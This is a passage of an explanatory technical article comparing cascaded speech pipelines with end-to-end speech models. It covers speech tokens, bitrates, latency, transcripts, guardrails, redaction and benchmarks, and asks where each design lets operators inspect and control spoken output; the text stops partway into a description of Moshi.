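# Cascaded and end-to-end speech models: where spoken output can be inspected and controlled

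## How machines produce speech and where it can be checked

A spoken dialogue system is a computer program that takes in speech and answers in speech. Examples include voice assistants, the voice modes of chatbots and the automated agents that answer customer-service calls. Engineers build these systems in two main ways. In a cascaded (or chained) pipeline, one program turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a third program reads the reply aloud. An end-to-end speech model is a single model, trained as one system, that takes in audio and produces codes for sound. Some vendors call such models "fused", "native audio" or "speech-to-speech".

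This difference affects supervision because people can search, filter and store text with ordinary tools, and do so much faster than they can listen to recordings. A pipeline needs text as an intermediate step. An end-to-end model may produce no text, or may produce text that has no influence on the speech. An auditor therefore has to find out where each system produces text and what the system uses it for.

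### One request, two routes

Suppose a patient rings a clinic and says, in an irritated voice, "I need to move my appointment to Thursday." The microphone turns this into a waveform, a list of air-pressure readings. A common sampling rate is 24,000 readings per second.

In a pipeline, the waveform goes first to automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns audio into text. Many recognisers are streaming, meaning that they process sound as it arrives. *Real-Time Short-Response Selection for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) defines such a recogniser as a function that maps all the speech so far to a partial text. The words "I need to move" can therefore exist as text while the patient is still talking. OpenAI's developer guide *Realtime transcription* describes a commercial version, in which the application receives fragments of transcript during the speech and a final transcript after the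 application marks the turn as complete.

The transcript then goes to the language model as text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model handles each token as a number from a fixed vocabulary and produces its reply by repeatedly predicting the next number. Here the reply might be "Of course. Would ten o'clock suit you?" Text-to-speech synthesis (TTS) turns that text into a new waveform. The synthesiser has to choose much that the text doesn't specify, above all the prosody (pitch, rhythm, loudness and stress).

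The pipeline turned the patient's audio into a transcript, then a written reply, then the reply's audio. Anyone can read the transcript and the written reply, but the patient's irritation was only in the original audio. The survey *Recent Advances in Speech Language Models* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) treats this loss as a main weakness of the pipeline. Paralinguistic information (what a voice conveys besides words, such as emotion, emphasis, accent and speaker identity) disappears completely when a text-only model sits in the middle. The survey also points to delay, since three complex programs run in sequence, and to errors that accumulate. If the recogniser mistakenly writes "Tuesday", the language model will probably offer times on Tuesday.

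An end-to-end model, as Cui and colleagues describe it, consists of a speech tokeniser, a language model and a vocoder. The tokeniser converts the patient's waveform into speech tokens, which are numbers from a fixed list that each stand for a short slice of sound. The language model continues the sequence by predicting the next number, as a text model does, and the vocoder turns the new tokens into a waveform. The irritation can reach the language model and shape the reply, but a person has nothing to read because the steps between the two waveforms produce only numbers that stand for sound.

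Most researchers, according to Cui and colleagues, depart from that pure case by giving the model a joint vocabulary of text and speech tokens, so that it can draw on what a text model has learned. Such a model can write text, but its design determines whether it writes before it speaks and whether the speech then follows the text.

### What a speech token is

Many speech tokens come from a neural codec, a program that has learned from data to compress sound and restore it. *Discrete Audio Tokens* (Mousavi, Maimon and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. An encoder turns each short stretch of the waveform, called a frame, into a vector, a list of numbers that can take any value. A quantiser finds the closest match to that vector in a fixed list, the codebook, and keeps only the match's position. A decoder turns these positions back into sound.

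A single codebook of modest size gives a crude match, so many codecs use several in sequence, a method called residual vector quantisation (RVQ). The quantiser finds the closest entry in the first codebook, subtracts it from the vector, and repeats the process on the remainder with each subsequent codebook. The decoder works from the sum of the chosen entries.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the value is the number 37 rather than a vector, and that the first codebook is {0, 20, 40, 60}. The closest entry is 40, which leaves a remainder of −3. If the second codebook is {−6, −2, 2, 6}, the closest entry to −3 is −2, and the two entries add up to 38. The second codebook reduces the error from 3 to 1.

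This makes speech tokens hard to inspect. Entry 1,417 in the third codebook, for example, has no definable meaning. It is a correction to the sum of two other entries, and it becomes sound only through the decoder. Calling some speech tokens "semantic" can also mislead. Mousavi and colleagues point out that "phonetic" would be more accurate, because these tokens track the sounds of speech and typically carry no semantic content.

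### How much fits into a second

It is easy to work out how much more a second of speech tokens can hold than a second of text. Yang (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Audio Generative Modeling*, gives the formula for a codec's nominal bitrate: the frame rate, multiplied by the sum over all codebooks of log₂ of the number of entries. Take eight codebooks with 2,048 entries each and 12.5 frames a second, the settings that Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024), in *Moshi*, chose for the codec of their speech model. Picking one entry out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. So:

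8 codebooks × 11 bits × 12.5 frames = 1,100 bits per second

For text, assume speech at 150 words a minute, which is 2.5 words a second. At roughly 1.3 tokens to an English word, that makes 3.25 tokens a second. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), on a speech model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists a vocabulary of 151,643 regular text tokens, and log₂ of that number is about 17.2. So:

3.25 tokens × 17.2 bits ≈ 56 bits per second

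The ratio is about twenty to one. It assumes 3.25 text tokens a second, which is approximate, but other plausible rates would not change the ratio much. Défossez and colleagues put English speech at around 3 to 4 text tokens a second. *TASLA* (2025), a paper on speech tokens that line up with text tokens, reports 51,903 text tokens in about 19,805 seconds of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, or 2.62 a second. At rates from 2.62 to 4, the speech tokens have roughly 16 to 24 times the capacity of the text.

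Both results are upper limits on capacity, and neither measures meaning. As Mousavi and colleagues explain, a fixed bitrate counts the bits needed to write down each entry's number, regardless of how often that entry occurs. If some entries are more common than others, or predictable from their neighbours, the stream holds less information than its bitrate suggests. The same is true of text, where only a few of the 151,643 possible tokens are likely to follow "Would ten o'clock suit".

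The thousand or so bits of difference carry voice, tone and timing, along with much detail that no listener would miss. Yang separates long-range structure from acoustic detail with a standard identity from information theory. Leaving aside the conditioning on earlier frames, it is H(s, a) = H(s) + H(a | s). Here H is uncertainty in bits, s is the structure that a model has to plan over a long stretch, such as the words, and a is the acoustic detail that remains open once that structure is set. H(a | s) can be large because room echo, the texture of noise and small shifts in timing can all vary without changing the content of a sentence, so many recordings of it are acceptable. But Yang warns against equating s with words and a with tone, since speaker identity and prosody can have long-range structure too.

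An experiment on 17 codecs gives some idea of where paralinguistic information sits in the codebook stack. In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) encoded recordings, then decoded them from the first codebook alone, from the first two, and so on up to the full stack. They ran automatic classifiers on every version and compared the results with those for the original recording. For each trait, they recorded how many codebooks were needed for agreement to reach 90 per cent of its full-stack value. The speaker's sex needed the fewest on average, followed by fluency features such as blocks and repeated words. Emotion, accent and non-verbal sounds needed more, and voice quality and age group needed the most. Among the non-verbal sounds, laughter needed fewer codebooks than sneezing.

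That study measures each codec against its own best performance, so the results show where traits sit in the stack but not how faithfully any codec preserves them. No single codebook holds tone, so watching one layer is unlikely to be enough to monitor it. Yang makes the general point that RVQ orders capacity but not meaning.

### Streaming and full duplex

A check on speech has to happen after the content exists and before a listener hears it, which leaves little time in conversation. Défossez and colleagues cite an average response time of 230 milliseconds across ten languages, compared with several seconds for typical pipelines in 2024. Streaming shortens the delay by overlapping the stages, so a synthesiser can start on the first words of a reply while the language model is still writing the rest. The Qwen3-Omni report gives a theoretical delay of 234 milliseconds before the first packet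 of sound, after which each frame adds 80 milliseconds of speech.

Delay used to be considered the pipeline's main weakness, but it is much less of a problem in a good pipeline than in a simple one. *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), which notes that most practical systems are pipelines, still describes delay as adding up across strictly sequential stages. But *Conversation Coach* (2026), on a voice system for practising difficult workplace conversations, cites analyses in which optimised pipelines reach competitive delays and keep the stronger reasoning of text models. In *Endpoint Anticipation for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue*, Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the end of a speaker's turn up to 2.56 seconds ahead, so that the language model and the synthesiser could start before the speaker finished.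 This saved 505 milliseconds on average and increased speculative computation by 28.4 per cent. It also complicates record-keeping, because the system will discard some of the replies it drafts early, and a log of everything the language model wrote would include answers that nobody heard.

Full duplex is the ability to listen and speak at the same time, without fixed turns. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) includes overlapping speech, backchannels (a listener's "mm-hm") and barge-ins, where one speaker interrupts the other. Overlap is common, taking up 10 to 20 per cent of spoken time by the figure that Défossez and colleagues cite. Full duplex removes the pause after the user's turn, during which a finished reply could wait for a supervisor's approval.

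Pipelines can also be full duplex. *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs* (2026) describes pipelines whose language model emits control tokens that make the system wait, respond or interrupt. It contrasts these pipelines with models such as Moshi, which process the user's audio, the model's text and the model's audio together in synchronized time steps.

### Source text and recovered transcripts

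Source text and a recovered transcript can match word for word and still differ as evidence. Source text is the text from which the audio is synthesized. In the clinic's pipeline, "Would ten o'clock suit you?" is source text, so if someone changes "ten" to "eleven" before synthesis, the patient hears "eleven". A recovered transcript comes from running speech recognition on audio, separately from the model that took in or produced that audio, so editing the transcript doesn't change the conversation.

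OpenAI's Realtime models take in audio directly, and a separate ASR model transcribes what the user says. According to OpenAI's reference documentation, the ASR model runs asynchronously, so its transcript may arrive before or after the Realtime model's reply. The transcript may also diverge from the Realtime model's interpretation, and OpenAI tells developers to treat it as "a rough guide".

Developers have reported transcripts that don't match what the model appears to have understood. On Google's developer forum, Sathurshanath reported in *Gemini Live API* that the model had responded correctly to "My wifi doesn't work" while the transcript on the screen was completely wrong. On another forum, Royi asked in *Inaccurate Transcript Despite Correct Realtime Understanding* how to save the transcript that the realtime model itself uses, and was told that there isn't one because the model reasons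 on the audio without first converting it to text. These anecdotes don't show how often the problem occurs.

OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in a developer notebook that using different models to transcribe and to respond can lead to discrepancies. Its partial remedy is for the application to request a text-only transcript from the same Realtime model after each user turn, outside the live conversation. This removes the second model and, according to OpenAI, lets the transcription use the context of the whole session. But the model generates its reply and the transcript in separate responses, so the transcript plays no part in producing the reply, and the two may reflect different interpretations of the audio.

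Pipelines also make transcription errors, but their logs still record the text the language model received. If the clinic's recogniser writes "Tuesday" when the patient said "Thursday", an auditor can see why the system offered Tuesday. When a separate recogniser produces the transcript for an end-to-end model, the recogniser and the model can make errors independently. The transcript may show "Tuesday" although the model responded to "Thursday", or a harmless request although the model responded to something else. Someone who searches these transcripts for misconduct will get false alarms and miss cases, and cannot identify either without checking the recordings.

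On the output side, the most important factor is whether the text or the audio comes first. A transcript can be recovered from a reply only after some of its audio has been generated. A filter that uses this transcript can stop the rest of the speech or flag the call for later review, but it can hold back words it has already recognised only if the system delays playback. Défossez and colleagues demonstrated the role of order in a single model, where one delay setting controls which comes first. The text determines what the voice says if it comes before the audio, and is a transcript if it comes after.

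Even at its best, source text determines the words but not how they are spoken. "Of course" can sound warm or contemptuous, but the logged text is the same either way.

### Four questions for every system

The labels "cascaded" and "end-to-end" give only limited information about a system. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* criticises earlier surveys for reducing the field to a single axis of this sort, which hides where in a system a decision happens. One vendor may also sell several designs. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide offers developers GPT-Live, a full-duplex model with a separate backend for reasoning, as well as single-model Realtime sessions and chained pipelines. For inspection and control, it is more useful to ask the same four questions about each system.

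Before a system speaks, the text available to read may be the whole reply, a few words just ahead of the voice, or nothing. The amount matters because a filter that has received only "You should stop taking" cannot yet classify the sentence.

The direct way to test whether the text determines the sound is to change the text and listen for a change in the speech. Text that a model writes alongside its speech can look exactly like source text and still fail this test. Text can also determine the words that are spoken but not the tone.

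Changing spoken output before the listener hears it requires both access and enough time. OpenAI recommends the chained design when each stage must be visible or replaceable, for instance to run policy checks before any speech is generated. The Qwen3-Omni report describes a similar point, between the model's text and its speech, where safety filters can be applied. The company that runs a model may have access at a point where the developers who rent it do not.

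A full record of the clinic's call would include the transcript the language model received, the reply it wrote, and the audio of both sides, since only the audio preserves tone. For an end-to-end model, the audio is the primary record, and any transcript recovered from it needs to be labeled as recovered. Storage is not a major obstacle, since an hour of one speaker's speech tokens at 1,100 bits a second takes up about half a megabyte, but turning the tokens back into sound requires the matching decoder.

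## The chained pipeline: recognition, language model, synthesis

In a chained pipeline, the developer's application passes text from one program to the next and can store, change or block it at each handoff. OpenAI's guide currently lists this design alongside GPT-Live and single-model Realtime sessions, for developers who want control over each stage. In June 2026 it listed only live audio sessions and the chain, which OpenAI recommended for "approval-heavy flows" and durable transcripts. Both versions of the guide put the chain's steps in the same order, which allows an application to withhold speech.

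### What the application receives

The recogniser gives the application a transcript. OpenAI recommends gpt-transcribe for finished recordings and gpt-live-transcribe for speech as it arrives. Both accept a description of the setting and a list of keywords, so a clinic could supply the names of its doctors and the drugs they prescribe.

Some recognisers also attach a log-probability to each token, which shows how likely the model rated it. In OpenAI's example for gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, the word "I" has a log-probability of −0.0000759, or 99.99 per cent. A much lower value on an important word would be a reason to ask the caller to repeat it. OpenAI will shut that model down on 26 February 2027, according to its *Speech to text* guide. OpenAI also warns that changing only the model's name in the code does not preserve every capability, so a clinic that relies on log-probabilities should check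 that the replacement supplies them.

The transcript then goes to the language model, which can call other programs, known as tools, to search records or book an appointment. OpenAI suggests that the application first save the transcript, then apply its policy checks before the language model replies, consult internal systems, and start the synthesiser only once it has an approved reply.

The application can therefore refuse a request before it reaches the language model, or reject a written reply before it reaches the synthesiser. The synthesiser never produces audio of a rejected reply, so the caller hears a pause or a stock phrase rather than a sentence cut off partway through.

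Developers have to build these checks themselves. OpenAI's sample program wraps the three stages in one object, feeds it three seconds of silence and handles only the audio that comes back. It contains no policy check and displays neither the transcript nor the reply, although the pipeline produces both as readable text.

### When "fifteen" becomes "fifty"

Suppose a patient rings a clinic's prescription line and asks for more of "the fifteen milligram tablets". "Fifteen" and "fifty" differ mainly in stress and the final consonant, which a poor phone line can blur. The recogniser transcribes the word as "fifty". The language model calls the clinic's ordering tool with a dose of 50 mg and writes a confirmation, which the synthesiser reads aloud.

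The patient could hear "fifty" after a fault at any of the three stages, but each fault leaves different records:

| Fault | Caller says | Transcript | Dose ordered | Written reply | Caller hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | fifteen | fifty | 50 | fifty | fifty |
| Decision | fifteen | fifteen | 50 | fifty | fifty |
| Synthesis | fifteen | fifteen | 15 | fifteen | fifty |

In *Introducing Eleven Realtime*, the launch post for a pipeline from the speech company ElevenLabs, Kim (2026) argues that text at every step lets a developer "tell a misheard word from a wrong decision". The transcript column separates those two faults only for someone who already knows what the caller said. After a recognition fault, every written entry is "fifty", just as in a call where the patient wanted 50 milligrams and got them. After a synthesis fault, the written entries are all correct. Only the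 wrong decision shows up as a contradiction in the text. An auditor needs the recording or a complaint from the patient to find the other two faults.

OpenAI's *Voice agent evaluation* includes the audio in its test procedure for this reason. In its example, a caller corrects the date of a restaurant booking. The evaluator compares the source audio, the caller's corrected intention, the tool call with its arguments, the final state of the booking system, and the spoken confirmation. The agent fails if it books the wrong day, books twice, or confirms before the tool call has succeeded.

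The clinic can also catch the error during the call if its agent reads the dose back as "one five" and waits for a yes. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests this skill with τ-Entity, described in its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. A voice agent telephones a simulated customer to collect one missing value, such as a time, an address or a medication, and decides when to repeat it, spell it or read it back. The agent passes a task only if it submits the correct value under all three audio conditions, two of which add heavy line noise or heavy speech effects.

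Another safeguard is to delay an action until the agent has finished speaking. ElevenLabs' *Unpacking ElevenAgent's Orchestration Engine* describes a setting that does this for tools that carry out actions such as payments and call transfers. The patient would hear "I'm going to order your fifty milligram tablets" and could object before the order went through. If a synthesis fault changed the spoken dose, the patient would object to a correct order, but that mistake is much easier to put right.

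### What a filter or a redaction step would do

An ordinary content filter would miss the wrong dose. ElevenLabs' filters cover categories such as violence, harassment and self-harm, and a sentence about 50-milligram tablets fits none of them. A few lines of code could catch the error by comparing the 50 in the tool call with the 15 in the patient's current prescription, and then stop the order. This check has to run before the tool does, because blocking the spoken confirmation afterwards would leave the order in place and the patient unaware of it.

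For rules that are harder to write as code, ElevenLabs' *Guardrails 2.0* lets developers describe a policy in ordinary language. A small model then returns "block" or "allow" for every reply. The developer chooses whether this check runs alongside the speech or before it. Running it alongside adds almost no delay, but the caller may hear a fraction of a second of a forbidden reply. Running it first prevents that but is slightly slower. After a block, the system can end the call, transfer it to another agent or a person, or have the language model try again with corrective instructions. It also logs which rule triggered the block and what happened next.

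Redaction removes personal information, and its effect depends on where it runs. *Redacting PII from agent logs and transcripts*, a guide from LiveKit, which makes software for voice agents, describes two methods. Rewriting the language model's output before synthesis changes what the caller hears, while rewriting the exported transcript changes only the record. Both examples search for fixed patterns, which can miss unusual cases. LiveKit explains elsewhere that speech is difficult for pattern matching because people spell things aloud, split them across turns and correct themselves halfway through. Its newer redaction feature uses a language model to read the conversation in context.

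Redaction can also destroy the evidence an auditor needs. ElevenLabs' *Conversation history redaction* describes a feature that runs after the call and puts placeholders in the transcript and bleeps in the audio. Its medication category includes dosages, so if the clinic turned that category on and the software detected both "fifteen" and "fifty", neither would remain in the stored transcript or recording. An auditor would then need whatever records the ordering system had kept to tell the three faults apart. Redaction may also leave some sensitive data in place, since ElevenLabs puts the detection rate below 100 per cent. The company's administrators may also have access to internal logs with the unredacted data, unless the customer chooses a mode that stores nothing.

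### Errors, delay and lost tone

The usual objections to the chain concern errors, delay and tone.

Errors accumulate when a task depends on several exact values. If a recogniser gets each value right 98 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all five values in a booking right with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. A mistake also persists unless someone corrects it. ElevenLabs says every request to the language model in its pipeline includes the conversation so far, so a mistaken "fifty" goes back to the model with each later turn.

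The handoff also discards information that could have corrected the mistake. Suppose the recogniser gave "fifty" a probability of 0.55 and "fifteen" a probability of 0.45. A plain transcript contains only "fifty". Suppose also that the patient's current dose is 15 milligrams, that 95 per cent of such callers want their current dose, and that the rest want 50. If the recogniser's probabilities reflect only the sound, the two readings have these weights:

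fifteen: 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.4275

fifty: 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.0275

"Fifteen" is now about 94 per cent likely. A language model with access to the patient's record may still flag the dose as questionable, but a plain transcript does not show that the recogniser scored the alternatives almost equally. A model that takes audio directly could in principle use both the sound and the record.

Delay matters most when the application has to approve a reply before anyone hears it. Suppose a reply is 60 tokens long, the language model generates 100 tokens a second, and a check takes 0.2 seconds. Holding the whole reply for a check delays synthesis by 0.8 seconds. Sending the first ten tokens straight to the synthesiser cuts the delay to 0.1 seconds but leaves them unchecked. Checking one sentence at a time falls in between, though a harmless first sentence can lead to a harmful second one. Faster models shorten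 these delays, but the application can't approve a complete reply until the language model has finished generating it.

ElevenLabs sells cascades but largely accepts the objection about tone. Its *Cascaded vs Fused Models* says that a pipeline has to reconstruct intonation, rhythm and emotion for the reply. The company considers a basic pipeline good enough for reading out account balances but inadequate for a frustrated customer. It also describes a hybrid in which the language model receives acoustic features of the caller's voice as embeddings, which are lists of numbers. This preserves some of the tone, but people can't read the embeddings, so the input is harder to audit than plain text.

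### Eleven Realtime: a cascade sold as one model

ElevenLabs launched Eleven Realtime on 20 October 2026 in answer to these objections. It is a cascade whose parts the company tuned together and offers under a single model name. Kim calls it a speech-to-speech model because it takes in and produces audio and can compete on the same leaderboards as fused models. Inferring its internal design from that product category would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

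According to ElevenLabs, its recogniser draws on the earlier conversation, and its speech models run in one place, which removes network delays between them. The language model also tells the synthesiser what tone to use, with instructions such as "reassuringly" or "with urgency". These changes to the basic pipeline can't recover the caller's irritation if the transcript doesn't capture it.

There are two versions, Max for complex tasks and Mini for cheaper conversation. The table compares ElevenLabs' launch figures with those in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* in December 2026.

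| Measure | Max, launch post | Max, December | Mini, launch post | Mini, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio (reasoning) | 98.8% | 98.8% | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| Time to first audio | 0.57 s | 0.57 s | 0.62 s | 0.62 s |
| Full-Duplex-Bench (turn-taking) | 94.1% | 94.1% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Arena preference rating | 998 | 993 | 988 | 984 |
| Arena task success | 87.1% | 88.5% | 60.3% | 59.9% |
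| τ-Voice 2.0 (customer service) | not given | 47.6% | not given | 46.8% |

ElevenLabs reported its scores accurately. The small differences in the arena rows come from later data, since *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, still listed 87.1 per cent in November. Kim also claims that no model is both faster and more accurate than Max. That was still true in December, when five models had higher reasoning scores and three responded sooner, but none did both. The closest was Phonic 1, with a reasoning score of 98.9 per cent and a response time of 0.61 seconds.

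However, Big Bench Audio suits a cascade well. Synthetic voices read out its 1,000 questions, which ask things such as whether an argument is valid or how many pieces of fruit someone owns. The words alone are enough to answer them, so a pipeline with a good recogniser can turn the benchmark into a text exam for its language model. The 98.8 per cent score is therefore strong evidence against the objections about errors and delay in clear speech, but no evidence about tone. The 0.57-second figure comes from the same questions, so it doesn't show how long an agent would take if it held each reply for approval.

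In the arena, people complete the same scenario with two systems whose names are hidden and choose the one they prefer. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a system's expected share of preferences is 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)). Max ranked ninth of the 25 rated systems, with 993 points. At that rating, it should win about 49 per cent of comparisons with a system rated 1,000 and about 38 per cent with the leader, a version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live rated 1,078.

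ElevenLabs left out the least flattering result, which comes from τ-Voice 2.0. This benchmark has 150 customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and a system usually passes a task if the company's database ends up in the correct state. Max completed 47.6 per cent of the tasks, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 (45.7 per cent) but far fewer than Google's Gemini 4 Live (75.0 per cent) and Phonic 1.1 (82.8 per cent). Kim recommends Max over Mini for heavy tool use because Max had a much higher task-success rate in the arena, but on τ-Voice the two are less than one percentage point apart. The arena's tool-use tasks include booking a dental check-up and ordering pizza, so its high success rates may not carry over to longer procedures.

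Older results partly support the idea of tuning a whole pipeline. In September, before Eleven Realtime appeared, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* included standard pipelines from ElevenLabs and its competitor Inworld. Both used the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but ElevenLabs' pipeline completed 90.5 per cent of tasks and Inworld's 69.9 per cent. The gap must come from the other parts or from how the vendors connected and configured them. But ElevenLabs' standard pipeline was already as successful at these tasks as Max is now. Its preference rating of 937 was lower than Max's 993, but most other systems' ratings also rose between September and December, many by 30 to 60 points, so the arena doesn't show that the new tuning made the conversations better. None of these rankings isolates the effect of a cascade, because the products also differ in their language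 models.

People can use a cascade's text for control only if they have access to it. Kim says the text between stages makes guardrails and redaction possible in ElevenAgents, the company's platform for building agents. Developers can also use Eleven Realtime outside that platform, through a separate interface compatible with OpenAI's Realtime API. They can switch from an OpenAI model by changing an address and a model name, but they do not get the platform's controls.

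### What approved text leaves open

Even if the application approves every word of a reply, the synthesiser can skip a word, repeat one or mispronounce a name when it turns the text into sound.

Researchers usually measure such mistakes by running speech recognition on the synthetic audio and comparing the result with the source text. The word error rate is the number of substituted, missing and added words, divided by the number of words in the source. Each error counts equally, so a low average rate can still include a few dangerous errors. For example, if the synthesiser drops "tonight" from the eight-word reply "Do not take the fifteen milligram tablets tonight", the error rate is 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. Dropping "not" gives the same rate but reverses the advice.

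The recogniser makes errors of its own and can also hide the synthesiser's. If the voice pronounces "wound" in "clean the wound" as the past tense of "wind", the recogniser may well still spell the word correctly, and the comparison would show no error. An application could run the same comparison on each reply before playing it, but this would add delay. It would catch many skipped words, but a recogniser that confuses "fifteen" with "fifty" in the caller's speech may also confuse them in the synthesiser's.

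None of the scores in ElevenLabs' launch post isolates these faults, and some benchmarks can't detect them. According to Artificial Analysis, the simulated customer in τ-Voice 1.0, the version before the one in the table, follows the conversation through the tested system's own output transcript. If a system wrote "fifteen" but said "fifty", the simulated customer would respond as if it had heard "fifteen". OpenAI advises developers to supplement automated scores with human listening, especially for pronunciation and naturalness.

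Approving the text also doesn't settle how it will be spoken, because synthesis comes after the check, and newer synthesisers control more of the delivery. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) describes a synthesiser that ElevenLabs designed to interpret tone, pacing, emotion and context.

Developers can influence delivery through style instructions that are separate from the words. OpenAI's *Text to speech* shows a request with one field for the text and another for directions such as "Speak in a cheerful and positive tone." The directions can cover accent, emotional range, intonation, speed and whispering. A clinic could keep the words "Your results are ready" and ask for a neutral voice instead of a cheerful one.

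These instructions are readable text that exists before the audio, so an application can check and store them as it does the reply. A filter that receives only the reply will miss an instruction to whisper or to sound threatening. This matters more when the language model writes a new instruction for each reply, as in ElevenLabs' pipeline, than when a developer sets one for the whole service. A complete log of words and instructions shows what the system requested, but someone has to listen to the audio to find out whether the voice followed the instructions.

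OpenAI will shut down its three dedicated text-to-speech models on 6 January 2027 and tells developers to move to gpt-realtime-2.1-mini, a speech-to-speech model that can compose its own replies. Developers who use it to read approved text will need to test whether it keeps to the exact words, because any paraphrase would reach the caller unchecked.

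## Speech models without text, and Moshi's text stream

In a cascaded pipeline, every reply exists as text before the synthesiser speaks it. A model trained only on speech never produces text, so it is the hardest to inspect. Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, falls between the two. It predicts speech tokens, but in each frame it predicts a text token first.

### Language models trained only on sound

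*On Generative Spoken Language Modeling from Raw Audio* (Lakhotia, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task of learning a language from recordings, without text or labels. Its generative spoken language modelling (GSLM) system had a tokeniser, a language model and a vocoder, like later end-to-end models. Developers train the three parts separately, according to *GmSLM* (2025), which applies the method to marmoset calls. The speech tokens, called units, come from k-means, an algorithm that sorts similar slices of sound into a fixed number of groups.

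Lakhotia and colleagues tried 50, 100 and 200 units and called the result "pseudo-text". A language model can predict the units one after another, like letters, but nobody chose what each one stands for. Their early system also learned little about the world. In a comparison by Défossez and colleagues, it answered 4 per cent of one set of spoken questions correctly.

GSLM2, from researchers at Meta, is a much stronger version of GSLM. *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single sequence of units has to preserve fine differences between sounds and also expose the larger patterns of a sentence, and that these two jobs conflict. Different layers of a speech encoder are good at different parts of this, so GSLM2 takes units from six layers at once. The encoder learns a separate list of 256 units for each layer during training, instead of getting them from k-means afterwards.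 A large network follows the sequence over time, and a small one picks the six units at each position one after another so that they fit together. A separate program predicts how long each unit should last, and a vocoder produces the sound.

The main tests present pairs of recordings, and the model passes if it gives the better one a higher score, so guessing would get 50 per cent. sWuggy pairs a real word with an invented one ("brick" and "blick"), sBLIMP pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one ("dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat"), and Topic StoryCloze pairs a story's true ending with one from another story. The largest GSLM2, trained on six million hours of conversation, scored 80.7, 72.9 and 90.5 per cent, compared with 64.8, 54.2 and 66.6 for the original GSLM. A speech-only model still needs roughly 100 times as much data as a text model to do equally well on these tests,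 down from about 10,000 times with the previous generation of units.

### Comparing GSLM2 with a cascade

Higuchi and colleagues also asked whether it would be simpler to transcribe the recordings and give the transcripts to a text model. They used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, for transcription and compared 300-million-parameter models trained on the same 6,000 hours of audiobooks, either as speech or as text.

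| Model | Tested on | sWuggy | sBLIMP | Topic StoryCloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text model, trained on correct text | Correct text | 79.5% | 66.8% | 84.8% |
| Text model, trained on correct text | Whisper transcripts | 70.6% | 71.0% | 75.4% |
| Text model, trained on Whisper transcripts | Whisper transcripts | 71.5% | 69.1% | 77.4% |
| GSLM2 | Speech | 76.3% | 67.2% | 78.9% |

The third row is the full cascade. GSLM2 beat it by 4.8 points on sWuggy, partly because Whisper tends to transcribe an invented word as a plausible real one, which removes the difference the test measures. GSLM2's lead on Topic StoryCloze was only 1.5 points. Whisper sometimes transcribed the same opening sentences differently for the two versions of a story, which added noise to the cascade's scores.

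On sBLIMP, the text model unexpectedly did better on error-prone transcripts than on the correct text. Higuchi and colleagues traced part of this to the synthetic voice that read the test sentences. Some ungrammatical sentences contained a word in capitals, such as "WHO", which the voice read letter by letter. A model could therefore reject such a sentence for its odd pronunciation without knowing any grammar. The same flaw may explain why GSLM2 scored slightly higher than the text model did on correct text, so the sBLIMP scores are weak evidence of grammatical skill.

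A newer test, a spoken version of LongTail-Swap, is less affected by this flaw and gives a less favourable result. GSLM2 chose the correct inflection in 75.5 per cent of pairs and the correct agreement in 69.8 per cent, compared with 90.9 and 79.1 per cent for the text model. The cascade did worse than GSLM2 on both, partly because Whisper altered the ungrammatical endings. But the cascade was better at telling which word made sense in a sentence, scoring 80.5 per cent to GSLM2's 75.6. At this small scale, working directly on speech helps most when the exact form of a word matters.

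Whisper's corrections can make a recovered transcript look more normal than the audio sounds. For an inspector, this is the most useful part of the comparison.

### What an inspector can read when there is no source text

GSLM2's units are partly interpretable. Higuchi and colleagues matched them to phones, the individual sounds of speech, and found that most units occur mainly with one phone. The units also last about as long as phones, roughly 70 to 90 milliseconds. An inspector could therefore build a dictionary that maps each unit to its most common phone, and use it to read the model's output before the vocoder produces any sound.

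The reading would be poor, because a dictionary of this kind, applied to one layer of the encoder, had a phone error rate of 35 per cent on English speech. "Ten o'clock suit you" has about 13 phones, so four or five would be wrong. A dictionary that used all six layers might do better. A trained classifier had an error rate of only 4.3 per cent on a different test, but it used the encoder's internal vectors, which contain more detail than the units. Recovering the words reliably takes something close to a speech recogniser.

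The other option is to generate the audio, transcribe it before anyone hears it, and release it only if the transcript passes a check. Higuchi and colleagues used transcripts to evaluate GSLM2's output, though not as a safeguard. To measure the distortion from the method itself, they converted real human speech into units and back into sound, then transcribed it. The transcripts scored worse than the correct text, although no language model had altered the words. A strange sentence in a transcript of generated speech could therefore come from the language model, the vocoder or the recogniser.

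An inspector can also rerun the vocoder on stored units and listen. This would reveal the words but little about tone, because GSLM2 doesn't explicitly preserve prosody. Textless models are built partly for languages with no written form. A conventional transcript isn't available for these languages, so the inspector would need someone who speaks the language.

### How Moshi produces 80 milliseconds of speech

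Moshi has a text stream for its own side of the conversation. It works in frames of 80 milliseconds, and in each frame it goes through the same steps:

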